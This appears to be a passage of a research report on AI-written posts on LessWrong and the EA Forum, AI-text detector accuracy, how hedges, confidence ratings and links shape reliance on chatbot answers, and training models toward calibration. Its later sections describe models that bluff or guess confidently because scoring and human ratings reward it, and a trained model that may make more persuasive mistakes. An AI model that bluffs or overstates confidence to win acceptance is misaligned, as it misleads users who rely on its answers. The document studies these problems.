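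The site automatically rejects a post if the text outside the blocks scores too high on an AI-text detector. This rule used to apply mainly to new users, but the moderators extended it to established ones and lowered the score that triggers a rejection.

Many authors objected. Neel Nanda, a researcher who studies the internal workings of AI models, dictates a rough draft, has Google's Gemini write it up in his style, and then edits it. The new definition seemed to cover several of his most popular posts. He said that if he had needed to label them, he would have broken the rule or published them elsewhere. One moderator answered that transcription followed by light editing was fine, and another noted that the four posts he had listed all scored 0.0 on the site's detector. That settled his case, but it suggests that in practice the rule depends on the detector's score and on whether a text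 seems generated to the moderators, rather than on the written definition.

Another objection was that good joint writing rarely divides into human parts and AI parts. The moderators' solution is to put the whole text in a block labelled as both human and AI, though they concede that this doesn't fit such writing very well. Some writers worried about words they had picked up from a model in conversation. A moderator explained that the ban on "borrowed language" covers whole phrases, not useful terms.

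Nanda also suggested letting authors declare that they stand by a post as much as if they had written every word. A moderator said this was roughly the real standard, but that people, including many experienced users, are surprisingly bad at judging whether they meet it. Authors who think they meet it can ask the moderators to check a post before publication. The moderators gave no figures. Like those at Hacker News, they are more likely to notice AI editing when it has gone wrong, but they also read far more of these posts than anyone else.

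In *LLM Acceptable-Use Policy*, the writer Gwern instead proposes judging posts only by the result. People would have to improve AI text before posting it, unless they were presenting it as a sample of AI writing. This would permit good writing done jointly with an AI, but moderators would have to decide whether each text was good enough, which takes longer than reading a detector's score.

Readers also complained that they couldn't see the blocks, because the text inside them differs from the rest mainly in its font. One reader almost protested that the announcement broke its own rule, before realising that its AI-written part was in a block. A moderator replied that the blocks were there for anyone who wanted to check, and that a more obtrusive design would discourage authors from using them. One commenter liked the subtle design because authors would use the blocks freely, "and then I'll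 know who to ignore". But authors read such comments too, and if readers skip labelled text, authors have a reason not to label it.

### Disclosure on the EA Forum

The EA Forum first tried relying on authors' honesty. In February, Fairless (2026) argued in *Reasoning transparency demands AI-use disclosure* that the forum should adopt strong disclosure norms, and in May the moderators began requiring authors to state at the top of a post if a model had helped write it. In *EA Forum LLM-use policy*, Tremlett and Francis (2026) describe this as a middle course. They didn't want a ban, because some writers find models very helpful and some readers don't mind the result. They also didn't want to rely only on votes, because a generated post can look worthwhile until a reader has spent time discovering that it contains only a couple of ideas.

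The commenter Owen Cotton-Barratt objected that a notice at the top of a post implied that something was wrong with it. He said authors might choose a way of writing that didn't require the notice, even if it made the post worse. Tremlett replied that the notice was partly meant to make AI drafting slightly less attractive, and that he expected it to make few posts worse.

Within two months of the rule, some users who hadn't used AI, or had used it only for research, were adding notices they didn't need, while low-effort generated posts began with a statement that the author had substantially edited and endorsed the text. Readers learned little from these notices because careful and careless authors could write the same one. Both had an incentive to do so, since a careful author risks an accusation by saying too little and a careless one gains from exaggerating their work.

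On July 3, the moderators dropped the requirement and began labelling posts themselves. The forum's software runs each post through the detector Pangram and, depending on the score, labels it "Partly AI-written", "Mostly AI-written" or "~Entirely AI Written", or leaves it unlabelled. It doesn't label comments. The moderators set the score thresholds cautiously, so they expect to miss some posts with a small amount of AI text. Authors can see their label in advance by saving a draft, and can dispute it with the moderators.

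The new system is harder on dishonest authors and easier on honest ones, but it depends on the AI-text detector Pangram. The moderators had already been using Pangram to decide whether authors should have disclosed AI use, and found it "remarkably accurate". However, they would rarely have known for certain whether a person or an AI wrote a post, so tests on texts of known origin are better evidence of its accuracy.

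### How accurate are the detectors?

A detector scores each text and flags it as generated if the score is above a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms (human text that is flagged) but increases misses (generated text that is not). Jabarian and Imas measured both kinds of error in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), using 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and matching passages by each of four language models. The passages ranged from restaurant reviews to extracts from novels.

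Pangram wrongly flagged less than 1% of human passages of every type, and it missed at most 2% of generated passages, whatever the type or model. GPTZero, another commercial detector, wrongly flagged up to 2.4% of human passages and missed up to 7% of generated ones. The claim that AI detectors don't work is true of some, such as RoBERTa, an older open-source detector that flagged between 31% and 78% of the human passages, depending on the type of text.

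These are best-case figures, because Jabarian and Imas chose the ideal threshold for each detector and each type of text after seeing the scores. Pangram's ideal threshold was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels. A forum has to choose its thresholds before it knows which posts were generated. Jabarian and Imas also suggest a more practical method, in which a site sets the threshold according to the false-alarm rate it can tolerate. Only Pangram could meet a limit of 0.5% and still detect generated text well.

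The research group Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of three AI-text detectors, Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai, at their default settings. Of 495 human passages by 99 authors, Pangram and GPTZero flagged none and Originality.ai flagged 19. All three caught nearly everything that newer models wrote from a simple prompt, but they missed 10% to 18% of passages in which the models imitated a particular author's style. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports no errors by Pangram or GPTZero on 200 human and 200 generated texts. But *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) found that Pangram's high scores for AI text largely disappeared after software rewrote the text to seem human.

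Detectors agree less on real publications. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared Pangram with GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated and 500 it had labelled human. GPTZero labelled 108 of the 500 AI-labelled articles human. At least one detector was wrong about each of those 108, and nobody knows which. Journalists may have edited many of the articles, which would make them harder to classify than the texts in the other tests.

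Mixed text is a particular problem for the EA Forum's "Partly AI-written" label. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on essays submitted before ChatGPT existed. Both detectors very rarely labelled these essays "AI", but false alarms were much more common when the researchers also counted the label "mixed". Epoch AI did not find this problem in its 495 passages, all by established writers. According to The Decoder, Pangram admits that the boundaries between its categories are "more of an art than a science". An author whose post is labelled "Partly" therefore has more reason to dispute the label than one whose post is labelled "~Entirely".

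### How often a flag is right

As with the stylistic signs on Wikipedia, how often a flag is right depends on how many posts are generated. Let *b* be the share of posts that are generated, *d* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* its false-alarm rate. Then:

share of flags that are right = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

The table applies this to 1,000 posts and a detector that catches 95% of generated text and has a false-alarm rate of 1%.

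| Generated posts | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 475 | 5 | 99% |
| 100 | 95 | 9 | 91% |
| 20 | 19 | 9.8 | 66% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 9.9 | 49% |

About nine in ten flags are correct when 10% of posts are AI-generated, but only 49% are correct when 1% of posts are. At that lower rate, catching every AI-generated post would raise the share of correct flags only to 50%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 91%.

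The tests can't show whether Pangram is that good. It raised no false alarms on 495 passages, but its actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, or somewhat higher because each author contributed five passages. If the rate were 0.6%, and Pangram caught 95% of AI-generated posts on a forum where 1% of posts were AI-generated, only 62% of its flags would be correct. If the rate were close to zero, almost all of its flags would be correct. A forum could estimate the rate by running the detector on several thousand of its own posts from before ChatGPT.

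The chance that a flag is right also depends on who wrote the post. LessWrong's moderators describe a daily deluge of generated posts from new users. If half of new users' posts and 2% of established users' posts are generated, a flag is right 99% of the time for new users and 66% of the time for established ones. Treating the two groups alike, as LessWrong now mostly does, is fair in one sense, but a larger share of the flags on established users' posts will be wrong.

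The harm from a mistaken flag depends on what the forum does with the post. If LessWrong wrongly rejects a post, readers don't see it until a moderator steps in. The EA Forum leaves the post up with a wrong label, which does less harm if readers don't hold the label against the author.

### What a label does to readers

Readers usually think less of an author who discloses using AI. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants in which disclosing AI use reduced trust, whether or not people already suspected it. *LLM or Human?* (2026) attributes these experiments to Schilke and Reimann, and adds that people with positive views of AI lost less trust. It also cites work by Rae in which an AI label did not change trust in the text's quality but made its author seem less qualified and less hard-working.

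Labels can also change how people see the text of news. Research summarised in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) found that labelling headlines as AI-generated made them seem less accurate, regardless of whether they were true or whether an AI had written them. In another study, readers trusted labelled articles less even though they rated them accurate and fair. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found the same drop in perceived accuracy in a representative sample of British adults, but limited effects beyond that.

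The label seems to cause this, since readers can't usually recognise AI involvement for themselves. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) found that a model's alterations had no detectable effect on trust when the posts carried no label. The paper also warns that a model can make a post seem more credible by adding material that nobody has verified. An author who doesn't disclose the model's involvement gets the benefit of that material without the penalty of the label, which helps explain why so many disclosures on the EA Forum were incomplete. Automatic labels remove most of that advantage.

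AI labels may also affect posts that don't have them. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes two findings that suggest how. When only some items carry a credibility warning, people find the others more believable, even after researchers explain how the warnings work. And when Jakesch and colleagues showed people human-written Airbnb profiles and said that an AI had written them, trust fell only if people thought they were looking at a mixture of human and AI profiles. A forum that labels some of its posts is such a mixture. If the first finding applies to AI labels, which nobody seems to have tested on a forum, the EA Forum's cautious boundaries may lead readers to assume that a person wrote every word of an unlabeled post, although the moderators know that some AI text gets through.

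It is reasonable for readers to trust labelled posts less if those posts are worse on average, and the EA Forum's moderators say that fully generated posts are nearly always worse. But a generated post gets the same label whether its author checked every claim or none. The label can help readers decide how much to trust labelled posts compared with unlabelled ones, but not which posts within either group to trust more.

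### Restating a model's mistakes

Brad West, a commenter on the EA Forum, argued that rules about wording are aimed at the wrong thing. Under such rules, someone who carefully checks the research and reasoning but works through many drafts with a model can get a label, while someone who defers to a model's mistaken research and writes it up in their own words goes undetected.

Nick Laing replied that he mainly wanted to know whether he was talking to a person. He thought votes could sort good research from bad, because readers can judge an argument for themselves. But they can't tell whose words they are reading. This is a good reason to label AI wording, but his argument relies heavily on votes. Readers can judge an argument's logic, but often can't tell whether its facts are right without redoing the research.

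LessWrong's moderators gave special prominence to a post about solar storms whose author had used a model for research. Jeffrey Heninger, a LessWrong user, later showed the post to an expert, who said its plasma physics was mostly wrong. A moderator conceded that it contained more errors than he would have wanted, but tentatively thought that its main thesis held up and that critics were wrong to focus on the use of a model. The March 2026 policy doesn't require a label for research done with a model, as long as the author writes the text.

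One LessWrong commenter cared far more about knowing when a model had supplied the facts than about who wrote the words, and suggested flagging any such facts that the author hadn't verified. Another replied that using a model's facts unchecked was ordinary bad research, no different from careless use of Google. The two failures are alike, but the first commenter thought that authors overestimate models and so make more confident mistakes than they used to.

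TsviBT's argument does apply to these authors, who can't properly answer questions about their claims. The forums' rules don't cover them, because neither a detector nor a moderator can determine from the text whether its author checked anything. The EA Forum's advice gives the example of two users who ask a model for statistics on laws about gestation crates, the narrow cages in which some farms keep pregnant pigs. The first user checks the sources before posting the figures, which the moderators recommend, and the second posts them unchecked, which they discourage. Both posts could contain the same sentences, and neither would get a label.

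## How readers respond to stated doubt, sources and explanations

A chatbot can accompany each answer with a hedge ("I'm not sure, but"), a confidence rating, an explanation or a link. Unlike a label that says who wrote the answer, these signals can give readers information about whether it is right. Researchers have varied these signals in experiments and measured what readers then believed. The results suggest that a signal helps only if it distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, or gets readers to do so themselves, and if readers then act on the difference.

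### The gap between the model's confidence and the reader's

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much of a model's internal uncertainty reaches its readers. For multiple-choice questions, they measured the model's confidence by the probability it gave its chosen option. For short trivia answers, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true". Readers saw the question, the answer and the model's explanation, but not these probabilities, and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

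In the first experiment, 122 Americans each judged 40 answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o. Readers and models were compared on how often a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. The models' internal confidence scored between 75% and 78%, and the readers' confidence scored 59% or 60%. The models' internal confidence contained useful information about which answers were wrong, but very little of that information reached readers.

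Readers also thought the answers were more accurate than they were. This is partly because the researchers chose questions on which the models' confidence varied widely. The models got only 50% to 63% of them right, and someone used to a more reliable chatbot would naturally guess too high. The choice of questions matters less for the comparison above, because readers and models judged the same answers.

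In the second experiment, 179 people read explanations that opened with a phrase such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Readers were more confident when the wording was more certain and when the explanation was longer. Long explanations, typically 64 to 115 words depending on the model, inspired more confidence than short ones of 24 to 34 words, which inspired more than a bare statement of nine words. The extra length didn't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. On the same measure as before, they scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with bare statements.

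These scores are low partly because the researchers spread the hedges evenly over the questions, regardless of the model's confidence. When they looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's confidence, they found that readers were better at telling which answers were likely to be right, and that readers' confidence was closer to the models' real accuracy.

Participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, however. Across these experiments, they gave the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time. A reader who learns that option C is probably wrong still has to choose among A, B and D. If the question had only two possible answers, such as two registration deadlines, the same warning would be enough to pick the other one.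 Steyvers and colleagues did not ask participants for an answer before showing them the model's, so the results don't distinguish overreliance from underreliance.

How much readers rely on an answer depends heavily on the phrase that introduces it. In a simulated trivia task reported in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it opened with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's", 92% with "I'm quite sure it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's". All the figures are multiples of four, so each phrase probably got only about 25 judgements, but the gap between "pretty sure" and "quite sure" is too large to be chance. A developer who wants readers to take a hedge as "70% likely" would have to test the exact wording.

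### A hedge on every answer

The earlier example with 100 two-option questions shows the effect of a chatbot hedging every answer. The person and the chatbot disagree on 40 questions, and the chatbot is right on 30 of those. Suppose that in these cases people follow a plain answer 80% of the time and a hedged answer 40% of the time. The table's "selective" hedge appears on 8 of the chatbot's 10 wrong answers and 6 of its 30 right ones.

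| Hedges | Wrong answers followed | Right answers rejected | Final score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 8 | 6 | 76 |
| On every answer | 4 | 18 | 68 |
| On a random half | 6 | 12 | 72 |
| Selective | 4.8 | 8.4 | 76.8 |
| Selective, and people follow only plain answers | 2 | 6 | 82 |

Like the general warnings discussed with that example, a hedge on every answer can make people less accurate. It halves overreliance but triples underreliance, so people get eight fewer answers right. It would still look like a success in a study that counted only how often people followed wrong answers. The selective hedge is quite a good signal, but it adds less than one right answer when people respond to it only half-heartedly. They gain much more when they treat it as a reason to keep their own answer.

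### Doubt that sends readers to check

In the table, people can choose only between their own answer and the chatbot's. If they can also look things up, even a hedge that appears at random may help.

An experiment with 404 American online workers tested how people respond to stated doubt when answering eight yes-or-no medical questions. Participants could use any resources they liked, and most also saw answers from an AI search engine that was right on half the questions. For some of them, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". Others saw impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The hedges were unrelated to whether the answer was right.

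People who saw only AI answers without hedges got 64% of the questions right, compared with 74% of those who had no AI. First-person hedges raised accuracy to 73%. Impersonal hedges raised it to 68%, which was not significantly better than no hedges. Among people who saw first-person hedges, 34% reported doing their own internet search when an answer had a hedge and 23% when it didn't. Searching gave them information that the hedge did not. They also did nearly as well when an answer had no hedge as when it had one, so occasional hedges may have made them more careful throughout.

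When the AI was wrong, a first-person hedge raised people's accuracy from 44% to 52%. When it was right, the hedge lowered their accuracy from 92% to 89%. Impersonal hedges had larger effects, raising accuracy from 33% to 48% when the AI was wrong and lowering it from 95% to 83% when it was right. Overall, hedges helped more than they hurt because the AI was wrong so often. If it had been right 90% of the time and people had reacted in the same way, a first-person hedge would have lowered their accuracy from about 87% to 85%, and an impersonal one from about 89% to 80%. First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system again, which gives companies a reason to avoid them.

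In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) asked 400 participants to solve two logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimate how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. Participants answered before and after seeing advice from GPT-4o. Some saw the same disclaimer with every piece of advice, others saw the words the model was least sure of highlighted, and others got guidance that didn't state the answer outright.

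These changes reduced overreliance, but people also rejected more good advice, and overall they mostly got no better at deciding when to follow advice. The exception was the disclaimer, which improved those decisions on the LSAT questions. That may be because people can check a logic puzzle by rereading it, but can't see all the chickpeas in a jar to count them. Bo and colleagues also found that, in some conditions, people's confidence rose more after they wrongly followed or rejected the advice than after they decided correctly.

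### Labels and percentages

Companies could show a confidence rating instead of relying on the chatbot's wording. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Should I Trust This?* with 5,151 American chatbot users. Each saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some answers were badly wrong, such as a starting dose of 500 mg instead of 100 mg. The answer came with a high or low confidence label, a confidence figure of 85% or 30%, source icons, source icons with confident or doubtful wording, or none of these.

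Among people who saw any confidence signal, those told that confidence was high rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5 on average, and those told it was low rated it at 3.62. Right answers also averaged 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62. The researchers had assigned the signal regardless of correctness, yet it affected ratings as much as correctness did, and both effects were small. The experiment measured impressions rather than decisions, so it can't show whether people would have taken the wrong dose.

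The effect may be small partly because people disagree about what the rating means. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight users and heard different interpretations of a percentage: the chance that the answer was right, the share of it that was right, or how closely it matched its source. One person took high confidence to mean that the chatbot had already verified the answer, "So I wouldn't need to do that." Even a well-calibrated 85% rating would discourage that person from checking, although 15% of answers with that rating would be wrong.

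Stated confidence can also raise readers' confidence more than their accuracy. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), seeing a model's answer raised people's accuracy from 63% to 69% and their confidence from 67% to 78%. In a group that also saw the model's confidence, accuracy rose only slightly more than in the first group, from 62% to 70%, while confidence rose from 69% to 85%. This group overestimated its accuracy by about 15 percentage points, compared with 9 points in the group that saw only the answer.

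### Explanations, links and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues gave 308 Americans eight obscure two-option questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. An assistant called Theta answered half of them correctly. Each answer came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. Participants could open the links but were not supposed to do their own searches.

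The middle columns of the table show how often people gave the same answer as Theta. The last two show the share of questions people got right, first in the experiment and then as it would be if Theta were right 90% of the time and people reacted the same way.

| Added to the answer | Followed when right | Followed when wrong | Accuracy, Theta 50% right | Accuracy, Theta 90% right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
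| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

People followed the wrong answers so readily because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people follow Theta more whether it was right or wrong, which reduced underreliance but increased overreliance. Links reduced both underreliance and overreliance. Links alone did best in the experiment, but on these figures, adding an explanation helps once the chatbot is right more than about 57% of the time.

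Links helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link got the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open any. People chose whether to click, so some of that difference may come from differences between those who click and those who don't. Nearly two-thirds of those who opened a link still went along with the wrong answer.

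These links were real, relevant and mostly accurate, but bad references can also raise trust. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) found that even randomly attached citations raised trust, though trust was lower among people who checked them. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025), a study of 4,927 Americans, found that broken or invented links raised trust in AI search answers as much as valid ones did. Links help readers tell right answers from wrong ones only if they open them, and otherwise work more like a longer explanation.

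A contradiction within an answer should be easier to notice because readers don't need another source to find it. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, the chatbot, Theta, claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as 213 million and the continent's as 430 million, which is about half. People still followed wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83% when it didn't. The contradictions were accidental and appeared in only three questions, so differences between the questions may explain part of the gap.

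### The same hedge in another language

Whether a phrase counts as a hedge depends on what readers are used to. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) prompted several models to answer exam questions in five languages and include a phrase indicating certainty or doubt. In Japanese, where speakers hedge a lot, 59% of GPT-4o's phrases were weak ones such as "I think", compared with about 4% in English. Strong phrases made up 80% of the total in Mandarin, 53% in German and 42% in English.

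The researchers then recruited 135 bilingual people who spoke English and either French, German or Japanese. Each saw hard geography questions in both languages, with just the opening words of a chatbot's reply, and chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer. They relied on confident openings 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. Japanese speakers also relied on hedged replies more in Japanese than in English. They had apparently learned that "I think" is often just politeness in Japanese, and people can be expected to discount a hedge that appears on everything.

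Translation can also change how reliable an answer seems. If someone has a model translate a Japanese reply word for word for an English-language forum, an ordinary polite phrase may read as serious doubt.

Rathi and colleagues estimate the risk of overreliance by multiplying how often a model's confident answers are wrong by how often people rely on confident openings. For GPT-4o, this gives a risk per confident answer of 7.5% in English, 9.6% in German and 11.7% in Japanese. But confident answers are less common in Japanese. Across all answers, the risk from confident mistakes would be about 3.1% in English, 5.1% in German and at most 4.8% in Japanese, so German speakers might be worse off than Japanese speakers. These figures leave out wrong answers that people accept despite a hedge, which are probably a bigger problem in Japanese. The participants never saw a complete answer, so the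 study did not directly measure accuracy, overreliance or underreliance.

### Questions from the chatbot, and copying its answers

Some chatbots now ask questions before they answer, such as whether the user would rather install a new lock or pay someone to do it. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested the effect on 180 people, who each used a chatbot for three everyday decisions. Two of the three answers broke a requirement stated in the instructions, such as an installation deadline. Half of the participants first answered two questions from the chatbot.

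People who were asked questions by the chatbot felt better understood and were more satisfied, but they spent less time reviewing the answers and accepted more of them unchanged, including answers with mistakes. They were especially likely to miss a mistake in a part of the decision that a question had covered. Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because the answers fitted their preferences better. But the questions also increased overreliance, even though they were no evidence that the answer was right. For example, a chatbot that asks about installation and then overlooks the installation deadline gives its user a false sense that installation is taken care of.

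The researchers also considered planting factual errors, which people could have caught by opening the sources attached to each paragraph. In a pilot with 21 people, one noticed the factual error and six noticed the broken requirement.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, recorded the clicks, scrolling and typing of 77 people who used a chatbot to solve a quiz, summarise an article and plan a trip. The researchers had planted false information in the chatbot's answers and checked how much of it ended up in people's work. People who let more of it through tended to skip reading the task carefully and to copy and paste a lot. Some had doubts and asked the chatbot a follow-up question, but accepted the false information anyway. People who let less through read the task first and edited what they pasted.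 These are correlations, and the study measured only how much false information people accepted, so it doesn't show whether the careful group also rejected good advice.

### When someone pastes the answer into a thread

None of these experiments tests whether people keep a hedge when they quote a chatbot's answer in a discussion. Many hedges are probably lost. They usually come before the claim, so a member who quotes only "registration closes on October 20" leaves them out. Confidence labels and coloured highlighting on the chatbot's screen often disappear when someone copies the text. If the habits that Liu and colleagues recorded carry over to forums, the people who paste chatbot answers most may also be the least likely to check them.

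The closest evidence comes from Li and Aral, who asked participants how willing they would be to share each answer with a friend. People were less willing when colours showed how confident the model was, even if some of the colours marked high confidence. Links made them more willing, whether or not the links worked. If people act as they say, they may post fewer answers in threads when the model's doubt is stated, and more when the answers include links, even invented ones.

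Whether people drop the hedge or the whole answer greatly affects how reliable the posted answers are. Suppose a chatbot gives 80 plain answers, of which 72 are right, and 20 hedged ones, of which 8 are right. If members post everything but cut the hedges, readers see 100 equally confident answers, 80% of them right. If members post only the plain answers, 90% are right. If they post everything with the hedges left in, readers can distinguish the group that is right 90% of the time from the group that is right 40% of the time. Researchers could find out which of these happens by giving people hedged answers to use in a forum reply and counting the hedges that reach the post.

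## Training models to say how reliable they are

If a chatbot hedged mainly on its wrong answers, people who read the hedges would know which answers to check. For this, the model needs a reasonably good estimate of its own accuracy and has to express it in words that readers interpret correctly. It also has to express doubt when users would prefer a confident answer.

Models already meet the first condition to some extent. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, the models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones far better than readers could. Much of the later research has aimed to get that information into the text.

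### Measuring calibration

The usual measure of a model's calibration is expected calibration error. Researchers group answers by stated confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

expected calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group × gap between confidence and accuracy)

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and states its confidence each time.

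| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 60 | 48 | 80% | 10 points |
| 70% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 0 points |
| 50% | 10 | 2 | 20% | 30 points |

The error is 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 30, or 9 percentage points.

A low error doesn't guarantee that the stated confidence is useful. This model got 71 answers right, so it could reduce its error to zero by attaching "71% sure" to every answer, but that wouldn't help anyone decide which ones to check. So researchers such as Steyvers and colleagues also measure how often a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one.

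*Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) compared ten ways of estimating a model's confidence on PopQA, a set of factual questions, many about obscure subjects. When models stated their own confidence, the calibration error was 59 points for ordinary chat models and 71 points for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. A separate predictor, trained to estimate whether the model would answer correctly, had an error of 8 points for both kinds. For the chat models, it also gave right answers higher confidence than wrong ones 82% of the time, compared with 65% for stated confidence. Another method had an error of 5 points but gave right answers higher confidence than wrong ones only 57% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

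### Why guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces confident errors to the way developers train and test models. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI.

Predicting text, the first stage of training, is a poor way to learn facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage. Models probably have the same problem with local voting deadlines.

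When Kalai and colleagues asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday, and told it to respond only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts instead of saying "I don't know". They attribute this guessing to the way language models are scored. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". Under such scoring, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining.

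They propose changing the scoring and stating the new rule in each question's instructions. A right answer would still earn one point and "I don't know" would earn nothing, but a wrong answer would lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a confidence threshold between 0 and 1. A model whose chance of being right is *q* can then expect:

expected score for answering = *q* − (1 − *q*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

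The expected score from answering is above zero only when *q* is greater than *t*. If *t* is 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The paper gives the penalty as 2 in this case, but its formula gives 3.) A model that is 60% sure can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from answering, so it should abstain. The table shows how the decision changes with the threshold.

| Threshold *t* | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score when 60% sure | Best choice |
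| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

No single confidence threshold suits everyone. A wrong guess does no harm in a pub quiz, but a wrong registration deadline can keep someone from voting. Kalai and colleagues therefore want the threshold stated in the instructions.

Their argument also applies to training, because developers often train models with the same kind of all-or-nothing score. According to *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026), training that rewards only correctness is known to worsen calibration and increase hallucination, the confident statement of falsehoods. Web search leaves fewer questions that a model can't answer, but the scoring still favours guessing when the search finds nothing useful.

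Better tests would not remove every incentive to sound sure. Developers also train models on people's ratings of their answers, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that this rewards confident responses whether or not they are correct. If raters prefer a confident wrong answer to "I don't know", this training will teach the model to bluff even if the developer fixes all the tests.

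### Training against a simulated listener

One way to counter this is to penalise a model for convincing someone of a wrong answer. *LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) does this with a second language model as the listener.

The model in training first wrote ten responses to each of 10,000 trivia questions, and the listener decided whether to accept each one. The researchers told the listener to ignore its own knowledge and blanked out the answer in each response, so it had to judge mainly by how confident the rest sounded. The best outcomes were accepting a right answer and rejecting a wrong one. Rejecting a right answer was worse, and accepting a wrong answer was worst. The researchers then paired better responses with worse ones and trained the model to make the better ones more likely.

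They then had five annotators judge answers to 100 trivia questions from the original and trained versions of a small model, Mistral-7B, leaving out questions whose answers the annotators already knew. The annotators accepted 17 wrong answers from the trained model, compared with 32 from the original, and rejected 7 right answers instead of 6. This result is better than those of most of the hedging experiments, presumably because the trained model's hedges depended on whether the answer was likely to be right. But there were only five annotators, and 17 of the 47 answers they accepted from the trained model were still wrong.

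The trained model also became more emphatic when it was right. Asked in which month the attack on Pearl Harbor happened, it answered December, put its confidence at 100% and added "Duh." Stengel-Eskin and colleagues acknowledge that users may find this annoying. A more serious risk is that the model, having learned to use detail and an authoritative tone to win acceptance, could make more convincing mistakes on subjects where it judges its own accuracy poorly.

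### Rewarding accurate confidence

A model can also learn to state a number. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes a method called RLCR, in which the model gives a probability along with each answer and earns a reward for both. The reward can be written as:

reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

Here *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the stated confidence. A model with a 60% chance of being right receives an average reward of 0.36 if it states 60%, but 0.20 if it states 100%. The average reward is highest when the stated confidence matches the model's actual chance of being right.

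Users would then have to decide what to do with the model's stated confidence. It might be simpler to let them set a threshold, as in the instruction that Kalai and colleagues proposed, and have the model abstain when its confidence is lower. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the first attempt to train this behavior directly failed, because the model refused about as often whatever threshold the prompt contained.

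He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, found a mathematical reason why raising the penalty for wrong answers can fail to change a model's behavior. The usual training method generates a group of responses to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. Suppose two of four responses are right and earn 1 point each, and the other two are wrong. If the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point, the rewards are 1 and −1, and the adjustment leaves them unchanged. If the penalty is 9 points, the rewards are 1 and −9. Their average is −4 and their standard deviation is 5, so they also become 1 and −1. The adjustment removes the difference between the two penalties, so the model has little reason to behave differently at different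 confidence thresholds.

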